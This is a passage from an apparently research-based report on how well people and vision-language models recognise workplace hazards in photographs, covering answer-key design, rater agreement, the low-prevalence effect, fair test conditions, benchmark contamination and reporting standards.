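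The mine study has a similar problem. Eiter and Bellanca found no significant difference between people who said they had received hazard-specific training and those who said they had not (p = 0.082). Only 11 of the 49 participants said they had not, and seven of those were students. All the miners and safety professionals had taken at least the 24-hour course for new miners, which includes hazard recognition, so some of the "untrained" group had received training. Participants also did not say when they had trained. Eiter and Bellanca point out that training helps most immediately afterwards and that performance tends to decline without regular practice. The study could easily have missed a small or short-lived benefit.

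How people train may matter more than whether they have a certificate. *Role of Safety Training* (Namian, Albert and colleagues, 2016) uses data from 51 active construction projects in the United States. Workers on projects with high-engagement training, which generally means practice and discussion instead of lectures or videos, identified a larger share of hazards than those on projects with low-engagement training. They also judged the risks to be higher, apparently because they had noticed more hazards. But the researchers did not decide which projects received which training. An employer that pays for better courses may also hire more carefully or plan its work better, and either could raise the share of hazards its workers identify.

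The pictures used in training can also affect how many hazards people find. Eiter and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Kowalski-Trakofler and Barrett in which miners found fewer hazards after training with close-ups of hazards than after training with pictures of the same hazards in their usual surroundings. A close-up of a low safety bank beside a mine road may teach someone what is wrong with it, but they still have to find the bank in a whole landscape.

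A reminder at the planning meeting may help more than a course beforehand. In the Construction Industry Institute's trials, using an energy-source board at that stage brought a gain of 24 percentage points. In the mine study, the gap between safety professionals and students was 14 points. The two studies measured different things, so their figures can't be compared directly to tell whether a board helps more than professional experience.

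### Hazards that people look at but do not report

A low hit rate can mean that people never looked at a hazard, or that they looked at it and did not report it. Better search habits might help with the first problem, while the second may require more knowledge of what is dangerous. Eye-tracking can partly distinguish between the two problems.

Lee, Shinde and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Personalized Safety Training*, showed 30 construction workers twelve 360-degree videos of building sites through a virtual reality headset. The workers averaged 8.5 years' experience and all had received safety training more than once. They watched each video for 30 seconds and then reported the hazards they had recognised. They had looked at 67% of the hazards they failed to report. For fall hazards alone, the figure was 57%.

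A camera that records the whole scene could therefore prevent at most about a third of such misses. To prevent the rest, a machine would have to interpret the recording correctly. The vision-language model in Zhou's experiment made errors at this step, although they were mostly false alarms.

In one of the videos, a worker walks beneath two raised scissor lifts, where a falling tool or the lift itself could hit them. Twenty-six of the 30 participants did not report this hazard. About half of the 26 hardly looked at the area, giving it 2% of their attention. Another fifth gave it about a third, and Lee and colleagues interpret their misses as inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. The rest gave it 60%, and Lee and colleagues attribute their misses to a lack of safety knowledge or a low sense of the risk.

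Eye movements alone cannot support such fine distinctions. People welding without fire protection briefly appeared in the same part of the picture as the worker under the lifts, so some participants may have been looking at the welders. Others may have noticed the worker but forgotten by the end of the video, or thought the danger too minor to mention. Lee and colleagues also note that people who have found one target tend to miss a second, which might explain why mineworkers had trouble with clustered hazards.

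People who are good at finding hazards seem to search differently. Hasanzadeh, Esmaeili and Dodd (2017), in *Impact of Construction Workers’ Hazard Identification Skills on Their Visual Attention*, tracked the eyes of 31 construction workers as they searched 35 images. Those who found the most hazards looked at hazardous areas, and returned to them, more often. *Measuring the Impacts Safety Knowledge Construction Workers*, which seems to draw on the same group of workers, links better visual search to work experience and to past injuries, whether the worker's own or someone else's. It measured eye movements, though, so the result is more about where people look than what they would report.

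People can look at hazards often without recognising them. In *Using Eye Tracking Technology to Evaluate Focal Attention Location*, Hardison, Sears and colleagues (2017) let 18 construction students look at three photographs for as long as they wanted. Depending on the photograph, 57% to 69% of the points their eyes rested on were hazards, but on average they named only 49% of the hazards. Students who spent a larger share of their glances on hazards did not name a clearly larger share of them (correlation 0.14, p = 0.32). This does not necessarily contradict Hasanzadeh and colleagues, who counted glances instead of calculating a share, because someone who searches a picture thoroughly will look more often at everything in it, including the hazards.

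In *Using Eye-Tracking to Examine the Cognitive Process of Hazard Recognition*, a virtual reality experiment, people with weaker hazard recognition also took longer to perceive or understand the hazards they did find. A time limit of 20 or 30 seconds could therefore make them miss hazards they would have found with more time, and exaggerate the advantage of more skilled people.

Aroke and colleagues tested whether attention explains the benefit of experience. They conclude that it plays a significant part, but they estimate that about four-fifths of the association between experience and hazard recognition remained after accounting for eye movements. None of their three eye-movement measures individually explained a significant part of the association. Most of the experienced workers' advantage over the students probably came from something other than where they looked, such as knowing how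 a badly placed ladder is likely to slip.

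## Who decides which hazards are in the scene?

The mine safety professionals scored 61% against hazards that researchers had put into the scenes, and the construction workers scored 43% against a list that safety professionals had written. A different answer key would have changed both scores even if everyone had given the same answers, and the same is true of a machine's score.

Some tests of machines have no answer key. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on ten site photographs and found that most of its outputs were coherent and matched common interpretations of the hazards. But without a list of the hazards in each photograph, nobody could count the ones the model missed.

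### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose a photograph contains five real hazards: an excavator reversing towards a labourer, an unprotected trench edge, a cable across a walkway, a frayed lifting sling and an unsecured gas cylinder. An inspector reports all of them except the cylinder. Her score depends on which key the examiners use:

| Answer key | Hazards in the key | Hits | Hit rate | False alarms | Precision |
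|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 100% |
| Sling left out | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1 | 75% |
| Five remote possibilities added | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 100% |

If the examiners overlooked the sling, her correct report of it counts as a false alarm. If they added remote possibilities to the answer key, such as a snake in the grass or a lightning strike, her hit rate halves, as it would for anyone who reported only the real hazards. An observer who listed all ten items would score 100% on both measures against this longer key, although half of those reports would be useless on site. A vision-language model can produce a long list more easily than a worker writing by hand, so adding remote hazards to the key is likely to raise the model's score more than the worker's.

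### Experts list what they see

Experts can recognise a danger that no rulebook mentions, and they can consider what a crew is about to do. For *SafeBuild-Bench*, construction safety experts choose one main hazard for each picture and write a short reference description. Allowing only one hazard keeps the marking simple, but a picture of a building site can easily show two. The three wrong options in each question come from a group of hazards that people often confuse with the right one, so a model could lose the mark by picking a second hazard that is also in the picture.

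Experts also overlook hazards. If three safety professionals each found 61% of the hazards, as in the mine study, and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 94%. But their misses would probably be related. People in that study found fewer than half of the fire and electrical hazards, and a panel is likely to miss the same kinds of hazards that its members miss individually.

The people who write the answer key cannot also supply the expert baseline. Everything a panel member found is already in the key, so he can have no false alarms, and every hazard that only he noticed raises his hit rate. A machine marked against the same key can never beat the panel, because anything extra it finds counts against it. Testing a second group of experts avoids this problem, but if they have the same training as the panel, their score partly measures how much the two groups think alike. If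 the organisers have kept each panel member's original list, they can instead score each member against a key compiled from the others' lists, which costs less.

### Researchers stage the hazards

When researchers stage a scene, they know a hazard is present because they put it there, even if no expert would notice it. Experts can therefore take the test on the same terms as everyone else, as they did with the NIOSH panoramas. *Hazard recognition in an immersive virtual environment* (2020) describes a virtual building site with ten known hazards. Participants got credit for a hazard if they pressed a button within a second of looking at it.

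Staging guarantees that the listed hazards exist, but a real quarry or workshop may contain others, and a participant who spots one will seem to have raised a false alarm. Researchers also tend to stage hazards that are visible and safe to set up, which rules out a real trench collapse, for example.

Image generators offer a way round that limit, but they don't always draw what the researcher asked for. Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to make pictures from 75 official reports of severe injuries in highway construction. Reviewers judged that the hazard shown matched the report in 62% of ratings for single pictures and 61% for sequences of four. They still found most of the pictures acceptable for training, which was their intended use. But a researcher who used the reports as an answer key would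 often be marking people and machines on hazards that, in the reviewers' judgement, were not in the picture.

### Annotators apply written rules

Written rules make a key easier to check, since anyone who disputes a label can look up the rule behind it. Ng and colleagues drew on 54 safety standards for traffic, construction and warehouses, but they still needed conventions to turn the standards into labels. A single box on a warehouse floor always counts as a violation. Annotators treat every lifted object as heavy, and a worker who grimaces or holds his back counts as breaking the lifting rule even if his posture is correct. These conventions help annotators agree, but a box labeled as a violation may not be dangerous. The conventions can also miss a danger, because annotators mark the scaffolding rule "Not Applicable" when a job needs scaffolding and none is visible.

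ConstructionSite 10k, a much larger collection, uses only four rules. Chen and Zou (2025), in *Are Large Pre-trained Vision Language Models Effective Construction Safety Inspectors?*, chose 10,013 clear, reasonably well-lit pictures from an existing set of site images and labelled them by hand. The rules cover:

- basic protective equipment for people on foot, including clothes that cover the shoulders and legs
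- safety harnesses for work at a height of three metres where the edge has no protection
- guardrails, fences or warnings at the edges of excavations three metres deep
- workers in an excavator operator's blind spot and within the machine's reach, while it is operating or has an operator inside

For each violation, the annotators drew a box around the offender and wrote one or two sentences explaining who had broken the rule and where. They also wrote a description of every picture. After about 2,000 descriptions, GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote the first drafts and people corrected them. This cut the time per description by about 20%. But GPT-4V was later evaluated on the description test, and any of its phrasing that remained after the corrections could have raised its score.

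Of the 1,326 violations in the collection, 1,000 concern protective equipment and only 70 concern workers near excavators, so an overall hit rate would mostly reflect how often missing helmets and bare legs were spotted.

Chen and Zou also had civil engineering graduate students take the test, and they regard the students' high precision as evidence that the key is sound. That is reasonable for protective equipment, where 96% of the students' reports matched the key, but only 59% matched for edge protection. The remaining 41% could be mistakes by the students or violations that the annotators missed, and someone would have to re-examine those pictures to find out. Chen and Zou do not report how often the annotators agreed with one another.

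A rule violation is not the same as a hazard, even when the rules are good. A worker standing without a harness at an open edge 2.5 metres up violates the US rule that Ng and colleagues use, which requires protection from 1.8 metres. The same worker does not violate the three-metre rules in ConstructionSite 10k, although the fall would be the same. A worker in shorts in a quiet corner of the site breaks one of ConstructionSite 10k's four rules, while a worker in full protective equipment beneath a suspended load breaks none. A high score against an answer key based on such rules is good evidence that a system can check those rules, but weaker evidence that it can find hazards.

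### Programs work from marked objects

A program can produce far more labels than any panel. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,099 workplace pictures in which people had already drawn boxes around workers, equipment and other objects. Its software links each worker to the protective equipment they are wearing, based on whether one box lies inside another and how far apart the boxes are, and then applies safety rules. This produced 110,581 questions with answers, and the team checked every answer by rerunning the program behind it.

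Rerunning a program catches inconsistent answers but not errors in the labels it starts from. If nobody marked a frayed sling, no rule can refer to it. Distances in a flat picture can also mislead, so a labourer 20 metres behind an excavator may appear to be touching it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a worker who has all the required equipment but is standing behind a reversing forklift, and they point out that recognising this danger requires understanding the whole scene. They let a vision-language model add some actions and relationships missing from the original labels, subject to checks. This broadens the answer key, but it also makes the test of other models depend partly on a model's judgement.

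### How far do safety experts agree?

Direct measurements of how often two safety experts list the same hazards in the same photograph are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from related tasks, and much of it uses a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI systems, has a worked example that carries over easily to photographs. Two experts sort 100 photographs into safe and hazardous. Each calls ten hazardous, but they have only five of those in common. They agree on 90 photographs, which sounds impressive. Two people who each picked ten at random would agree on about 82, however, so kappa is

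(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, 0.44 is "moderate".

Experts can agree closely on written accounts of accidents. For *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), two specialists independently sorted statements from accident reports by their role in the accident, such as the event itself or the resulting harm. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for construction and between 0.83 and 0.91 across four collections. But someone had already divided the reports into statements, so the specialists did not have to decide what was worth noticing.

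Pictures seem to be harder. When reviewers in the study by Neece and colleagues judged whether a pictured hazard matched its report, kappa was 0.34 for single pictures and 0.41 for sequences. Three of the six reviewers were students rather than construction professionals, so these figures may understate how well experienced professionals would agree. Judging the size of a risk can be harder still. In *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment*, observers used six established methods to rate the risk of repetitive hand work, and kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.65. The method with the lowest kappa had the highest raw agreement, 83%, probably because observers gave most jobs the same rating.

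A fixed checklist may help people agree on which hazards are present. In *Evaluation of the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired (HEAVI)*, one expert and two non-experts checked 20 homes for 119 possible fall hazards. The expert found an average of 36 per home and the non-experts found 33 and 32, which was not a significant difference. They may still have ticked different items, and a checklist cannot reveal a hazard that its writers left out.

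Who the raters are also matters. *A hazardous substance exposure prevention rating method for intervention needs assessment* describes a check in which two industrial hygienists assessed 36 production areas on the same day without conferring. But both had helped to write the rating guide, so their agreement would be poor evidence of how well two raters new to the guide would agree.

Many teams discuss disagreements until they reach a single answer and keep only that. It would be better to keep the individual judgements too, and to calculate agreement before the discussion, as the accident-narrative researchers did. If only one of 17 experts lists a hazard, the other 16 may have overlooked it or may have seen it and thought it harmless. Having all 17 vote on the combined list would distinguish the two cases. The key could then record that, say, 12 of the 17 accept the hazard, and the organisers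 could report scores separately for agreed and disputed hazards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends adding cases on which experts initially disagreed to the labelling guide, to help the next annotator.

### Unusual or dangerous?

Part of the disagreement comes from scenes that look wrong without being dangerous. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this distinction. It defines a scene as hazardous if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate harm to people or put property in serious danger, and as anomalous if something in it clearly violates expectations for that kind of place. Of the test's 610 computer-generated pictures, 213 are safe, 113 are only anomalous, 111 are only hazardous and 173 are both. The word "immediate" excludes slow harm, so a cloud of silica dust might not count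 as a hazard.

They tested six models, all since superseded, and concluded that the models often mistook unusual scenes for dangerous ones. In a second set of pictures, for example, ketchup on a person was mistaken for blood. With plain instructions, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the hazardous scenes in the main set, but only 69% of the scenes it called hazardous were. With four worked examples, the figures were 90% and 80%. The examples may have improved the model's understanding of danger, or they may just have taught it what these annotators counted as hazardous. The precision figures (69% and 80%) also combine false alarms on odd scenes with false alarms on ordinary ones, so we can't tell from them how many of the false alarms were due to oddness.

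The annotators had trouble with the same distinction. A few researchers, none of them safety experts, labelled each picture independently and then discussed their labels. They agreed less often about anomalies than about hazards, and they dropped any picture they could not all agree on. They do not report how many they dropped.

Dropping ambiguous scenes makes the answer key more reliable but the human baseline misleading. People agree on the scenes that remain, so a new test-taker will probably agree too. Suppose 20 of 100 scenes are ambiguous and a later site visit establishes what was there. A person judges 90% of the clear scenes correctly and 60% of the ambiguous ones, or 84% overall. A machine also gets 90% of the clear scenes right but only 40% of the ambiguous ones, or 80% overall. With the ambiguous scenes removed, both score 90%. The test then overstates the person's performance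 and no longer shows that the machine is worse on ambiguous scenes, where a site most needs good judgement.

*SafeBuild-Bench* may bias the comparison further. It selected pictures partly because a small vision-language model was unsure about them, then gave priority to those that were visually clear. Experts settled ambiguous cases by discussion. The resulting set is likely to be harder for models and easier for people than a random sample from the same sites. That makes sense for finding a model's weaknesses, but a human score on it would not be a fair estimate of how well people spot hazards at work.

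### Repairing the key

The most useful fix is to judge unlisted hazards after the test. The organisers collect every reported hazard that is not in the answer key, rewrite the reports in the same plain style, and give them to judges who do not know which came from people and which from machines. If the judges accept a hazard, the organisers add it to the key and rescore everyone. The inspector who spotted the frayed sling would then get credit for it, and the score of anyone who missed it would fall.

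Albert, Pandit and Patil's 120-item key for the construction photographs already allowed for hazards that workers had found. Among the machine tests, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios*. They examined false alarms on pictures from inspection robots and traced most to glare, reflections, shadows and similar visual problems rather than to real hazards. They were looking for causes and do not describe correcting the key.

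Even a corrected key contains only hazards that somebody noticed, so missing a hazard that everyone else also missed lowers nobody's score. The mix of participants can also bias the key. If ten models and three people take the test, most of the additions will probably be things that models tend to report, and the people's hit rate will fall. Taking additions from equal numbers of people and models would reduce this bias.

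An "unknown" label would let organisers keep many of the pictures they now drop. Zhu and colleagues' software records protective equipment as missing only if the relevant part of the body is visible and the equipment is clearly absent. Otherwise it records "unknown". This is more informative than the "Not Applicable" label used by Ng and colleagues, which covers both rules that are irrelevant to the picture and workers whose heads are out of the frame. For an unknown item, "I can't tell from here" should count as a correct answer. On a real site it is often the most useful answer, because someone can then go and check.

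Grading hazards by severity would stop a trip hazard from counting as much as a lethal one. Liu and colleagues grade scenes from I, the most serious, to IV, which means no safety concern. The same condition can have a different grade in a different workplace:

| Condition | Oil, gas and chemicals | Coal conveyor | Tunnel | Power | Metallurgy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hard hat | I | I | II | II | I |
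| Smoking | I | I | III | I | II |
| Pooled water | II | III | III | II | III |

The worst hazard sets the grade for the whole scene. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it can reward a model for being right by luck. A model that imagines smoke in a chemical plant and overlooks a missing hard hat can still give the correct grade, I. Grading each hazard separately would avoid this. Severity grades alone would not prevent padding, because a hazard such as a lightning strike can be severe but unlikely. The key would also need estimates of likelihood, and readers in the Edinburgh study of method statements sometimes disagreed widely on those.

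Accident records can provide an outside check on which hazards a key includes and how much each should count. In the virtual building site with ten hazards, an unprotected ladder accounted for about 5% of all the hazards that participants recognised, and a gas cylinder for about 19%. These are shares of all recognitions, not hit rates, so each hazard would have accounted for 10% if people had found all ten equally often. The researchers contrast these shares with older figures that attribute around 10% of construction injuries and deaths to unprotected ladders and only 5% of deaths to hazards like the cylinder. A key that weights the two equally would therefore give people as much credit for noticing the cylinder, which is less likely to hurt them, as for noticing the ladder.

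Records, too, are incomplete, because they cover only harm that has already happened and often miss illnesses that appear decades after exposure. Investigators also know things that no observer could have seen beforehand, such as a fault inside a machine. When Zhu and colleagues wrote questions from accident reports, they marked whether each piece of evidence was visible in the picture, needed some explanation from the text, or appeared only in the report. A hazard that appears only in the report does not belong in the answer key for a photograph, even if it has caused many deaths.

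## Do people and machines face the same task?

Even with a good answer key, a comparison is unfair if the person and the machine take different tests. Suppose a worker has 30 seconds to look at a photograph on a phone and write down what is wrong in the scene, while a model receives the full-size file, a list of hazard types to check and no limit on the length of its answer. The model may well score higher, but nobody could tell how much of its lead came from the conditions.

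How closely the conditions should match depends on what the comparison is for. A test of skill at reading pictures needs to give people and software the same pictures, instructions and number of answers. A test of whether software can replace an examiner's round should let each work as it would on site, with the examiner walking around, listening and asking questions, and the software using whatever its cameras supply.

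### Time, pictures, answers and site knowledge

The experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much test conditions can affect human accuracy. People who read the question first and looked at the pictures for as long as they liked answered 81% correctly. People who saw the same pictures for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards answered 67% correctly, and on one of the ten question sets the gap was 24 points. Unlimited viewing alone raised accuracy by about nine points. Reading the question first added another five points when viewing time was unlimited, but only two when people had just a glimpse.

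Hazard tests also differ in whether observers know what to look for. Uddin and colleagues asked workers to report every hazard they could find, whereas Zhou asked models whether a struck-by hazard was present. A person answering Zhou's question could ignore everything except the worker and the excavator.

Picture size made little difference in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, but fine detail probably did. Three sets supplied only 30% of all the questions, but about three-quarters of those that strong models got right and most unhurried viewers got wrong. Some targets in those sets may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. A frayed lifting sling in a wide site photograph could be just as hard to see. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in, or else labelling their score as limited by the display. If software shrinks a picture before the model processes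 it, the model may be unable to detect a crack that a person can see.

A model can write a long list more easily than a worker can, so organisers should either set the same limit on answers for both or penalise false alarms. If each worker examines a photograph once, the fair comparison is with the model's average over several runs, because taking its best run out of five gives it five attempts. In Uddin and colleagues' study, each worker saw only two of the 16 photographs. The best individual score would be a poor target for a model tested on all 16, because the top scorer may have been given two easy ones.

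Knowledge of the site is harder to equalise. In *From the Laboratory to the Field*, a paper on training software for miners, Eiter, Helfrich and colleagues (2019) point out that quarry workers need to know how the rock at their own site behaves before they can spot an unstable face. Examiners cannot use that knowledge when they are tested on pictures of another quarry. They could use it in a test on their own site, and the model could then be given the site plans and the method statement.

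### When hazards are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

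Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, clothes, fruit and birds. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. The participants knew how rare the tools would be, and the researchers had warned them not to slip into answering "absent" automatically. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their miss rates at the same three frequencies were 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people usually noticed the rare tools but answered too fast.

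That explanation suits a task with 1,400 displays and answers in under three seconds. It works less well for professionals who take their time, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists read there showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, with half of them showing cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

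The clinic and the test session differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation, at least, should have improved performance in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It supports the view that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report them, not worse at telling them from harmless items. Response bias moved towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while discriminability did not reliably change. Professionals showed no sign of being less affected than novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

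The shift was larger when people got feedback after every search on whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment with moving road scenes in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. Workers rarely get immediate feedback on a hazard they have ignored, so laboratory figures could exaggerate what happens on site. However, danger does not seem to prevent the effect. Other driving studies, including *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, have found that people miss rare hazards more often than common ones.

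Tests of hazard recognition are at the opposite extreme. Uddin and colleagues' photographs each contained at least five hazards, Bahn's were supposed to contain ten, and only eight of the 32 NIOSH panoramas contained none. Anyone asked to list the hazards in such a picture can safely assume there are some and has good reason to keep looking.

The assumption could reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a model finds 80% of hazards however rare they are, while an examiner, like the radiologists, finds 88% in a test but 70% at work. The examiner would lead by eight points in the test, but the model would lead by ten at work. If a model judges each picture separately, with fixed settings, earlier pictures don't affect its judgments, so its hit rate should hold steady as hazards become rarer, although a larger share of its alarms will be false.

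Trip hazards are common on building sites, unlike the targets in a screening clinic, so the tendency to miss rare targets is more likely to affect particular kinds of hazard than hazards in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A crew that sees loose cables every day and a leaking gas cylinder once in five years could show the same pattern. People also tend to miss a second target after finding the first, which can lower their scores on photographs with many hazards, so it is not certain that these tests overstate human performance overall.

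Incentives can reduce the low prevalence effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people's own motivation also reduces it. A human baseline from volunteers with nothing at stake may therefore be too low. However, a bonus for every hazard found would reward people for reporting hazards that aren't there, unless false alarms were penalised.

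### Attention over a long watch

Attention also declines during a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes tasks like this, in which a signal comes and goes, from examining a picture that stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. A spotter behind an excavator does the first kind of task and a manager reviewing site photographs does the second, but rare items are easy to miss in both.

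People's minds wander in the second kind of task too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The finding is new and depends on people's own reports. It is also hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, because lapses of attention should reduce discriminability, and Caruso and colleagues found no consistent reduction.

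A machine does not get bored, but short tests do not measure that advantage. Two photographs take a few minutes, and even the NIOSH panoramas required at most about an hour of searching. If a spotter and a camera system both catch nine hazards out of ten at the start of a shift, they will score the same on a short test, though the spotter may catch only seven out of ten by mid-afternoon. Short tests also miss some of the machine's weaknesses, because over a full shift the lens can gather dust, the sun can drop into the frame and the network can fail.

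The radiology study suggests a better test. Organisers could insert pictures of known hazards into the stream of site images that a human reviewer and the software both examine, at a realistic rate and over normal working hours. The test would be slow, because if 1% of the pictures showed hazards, including 50 hazard pictures would require 5,000 pictures in total.

### Memory aids and worked examples

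Developers often give a model detailed instructions, such as a list of energy sources to check one by one, or a few pictures with sample answers. This help can change the model's score considerably, and is roughly equivalent to a short training session for a worker. If the model gets it, the people it is compared with should get it too.

The best evidence on how an aid affects workers comes from six crews who gained 24 percentage points when they used the Construction Industry Institute's energy-source board at the planning stage. They were anticipating hazards in their own jobs, so the gain with photographs might be smaller or larger. But 24 points is more than many of the differences a developer would advertise. If workers looking at the 16 photographs gained as much, their hit rate would rise from 43% to 67%.

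The list would give a model a further advantage on those photographs, because the safety professionals used the same list to write the answer key. Uddin and colleagues do not mention giving the workers any such aid. A model instructed to check in turn for gravity, motion, chemical and radiation hazards would be prompted to look for the hazards that workers hardly ever reported, which fall under two of those headings.

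Worked examples also show what a particular test counts as a hazard. An example from ConstructionSite 10k might show that an unprotected edge counts only at a height of three metres or more, a rule that an experienced builder could not guess and might dispute. Showing people the same examples and explanations would remove the advantage this gives a model.

The most informative design would test both people and the model with and without a list as an aid. Suppose workers score 45% without the list and 65% with it, while the model scores 50% and 70%. Comparing the model's 70% with the workers' 45% would suggest a 25-point lead, but the lead is five points when both have the list or neither does. For a site that already uses energy boards at its morning meetings, the workers' 65% is the relevant baseline.

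### What a photograph leaves out

People in a workplace can notice hazards using information that a photograph doesn't contain. A labourer with his back to an excavator may hear its engine note change. An examiner can smell solvent, feel a platform shake, or remember that the crew took a guard off the conveyor yesterday.

Even the NIOSH panoramas, which were life-size and unusually detailed, left a lot out. Bellanca, Orr and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Hazard Identification in Surface Stone Mines in a Virtual Environment*, describe how the team joined 20 shots into each flat, still scene. Moving people and vehicles spoiled the joins, so editors masked them so that each appeared in only one shot. The photographers also tried to keep objects at least five metres from the camera, because anything closer would have looked too large on screen. Bellanca and colleagues considered still pictures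 adequate because miners generally inspect large equipment from a distance. That seems reasonable for a cracked rock face, but a still picture may not show whether an excavator is reversing or parked.

These omissions probably disadvantage people more than they do a machine that only ever receives images, because an examiner's job involves much more than looking at photographs.

There is little direct evidence that people who do well with photographs also find more hazards at work. In the nearest comparison, Perlman and colleagues found that people did better on a virtual tour than with photographs and documents, but nobody followed the participants onto a real site.

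The link between hazard recognition and injuries is also weaker than it sounds. Uddin and colleagues cite earlier research that associates poor hazard recognition with higher injury rates, and note that OSHA treats unrecognised hazards as a root cause of accidents. In their paper on the training software, Eiter and colleagues write only that fewer accidents are "presumed" to follow from better knowledge of hazards. This is sensible, since people can't deliberately avoid a danger they haven't recognised, but it doesn't show that scoring ten points higher on a photo test would prevent any injuries.

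A direct study would give the same workers a photo test and a walk round a real site, then track their injuries. The two tests are feasible, but tracking injuries would require a very large group. If three workers in 100 are hurt each year, 287 workers would have about nine injuries a year, too few to reveal any but the strongest relationship between test results and injuries.

### Pictures the model has seen before

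A model learns from large collections of text and images, which may include the test itself. If a test photograph and its list of hazards were in the training data, the model could give the right answers without recognising the hazards.

Researchers publish their hazard tests, so the pictures and answers may end up in a model's training data. Uddin and colleagues' freely available paper includes one of the 16 photographs together with its hazards. NIOSH put 31 of its 32 panoramas into EXAMiner, a downloadable training program that identifies the hazards after each session. Pictures inside a program may be less likely to reach a training set than pictures on a web page, but developers who want to test a model with them should not assume that they have stayed out. Miners who trained with EXAMiner would also have an advantage on the panoramas because they could have seen the answers, so organisers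 should ask participants whether they have used it.

One way to check whether a model has already seen a test's photographs is to photograph new scenes of the same kinds and give both sets to people and to the model. If people do equally well on both but the model scores 15 points lower on the new set, it has probably seen the old one before. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that organisations relying on benchmark results to show regulatory compliance should have to disclose whether anyone has tested for this kind of contamination. The proposal would not necessarily require them to publish the test items in current use, since that would cause another leak. A hazard test could do the same by keeping its photographs private while publishing how the organisers chose them and who wrote the answer key.

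### What a report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for what developers should report about tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The right-hand column below adapts its guidance on human baselines to hazard recognition.

| STREAM asks for | In a hazard study this would mean |
|---|---|
| Number of people, their qualifications and how the organisers recruited them | Trade, years in it, any safety role, and whether an employer chose who took part |
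| Scores with a measure of uncertainty | Hit rates and false alarms for each group, with confidence intervals |
| Differences between the human and machine tests | Scenes per person, instructions, worked examples, zoom and limits on answers |
| Time allowed and time actually spent | Seconds or minutes per scene |
| Resources available | Energy lists, checklists, site plans and method statements |
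| How the organisers motivated people | Pay, bonuses and what the bonuses rewarded |

Hazard studies should also report how many scenes contained no hazard, whether participants knew that, whether they received feedback as they went, and whether the pictures had ever been public. Even the careful study by Uddin and colleagues, which describes its workers' trades, experience and recruitment, states no time limit and does not report how long people took.

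When developers have no human baseline, STREAM asks them to explain why and offer another point of comparison. STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed test could still satisfy it.

The paper also warns that a baseline will be too low if the people tested lack the time, tools or motivation to do well. In a chemical or biological evaluation, a low baseline makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is at least a cautious error, but in a test of hazard recognition it makes the machine look safer than it is.

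## How should misses and false alarms be scored?

A test that counts only hits would give the top score to an observer who calls everything a hazard, even though nobody on a site could use the reports. InternVL3.5-8B, one of the two models Zhou tested on worker-and-excavator scenes, answered "HAZARD" to all 710 pictures, although half of them showed a worker well clear of the machine.

Most tests of people could not have identified such an observer because they scored only hits. Eiter and colleagues do not report false alarms either, although their participants searched hazard-free panoramas 392 times. The exceptions are a survey of ironworkers, an experiment with 77 construction workers, a trial of training software with 30 students, and the ConstructionSite 10k test, for which Chen and Zou report the precision of their graduate students.

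### Separating skill from readiness to raise an alarm

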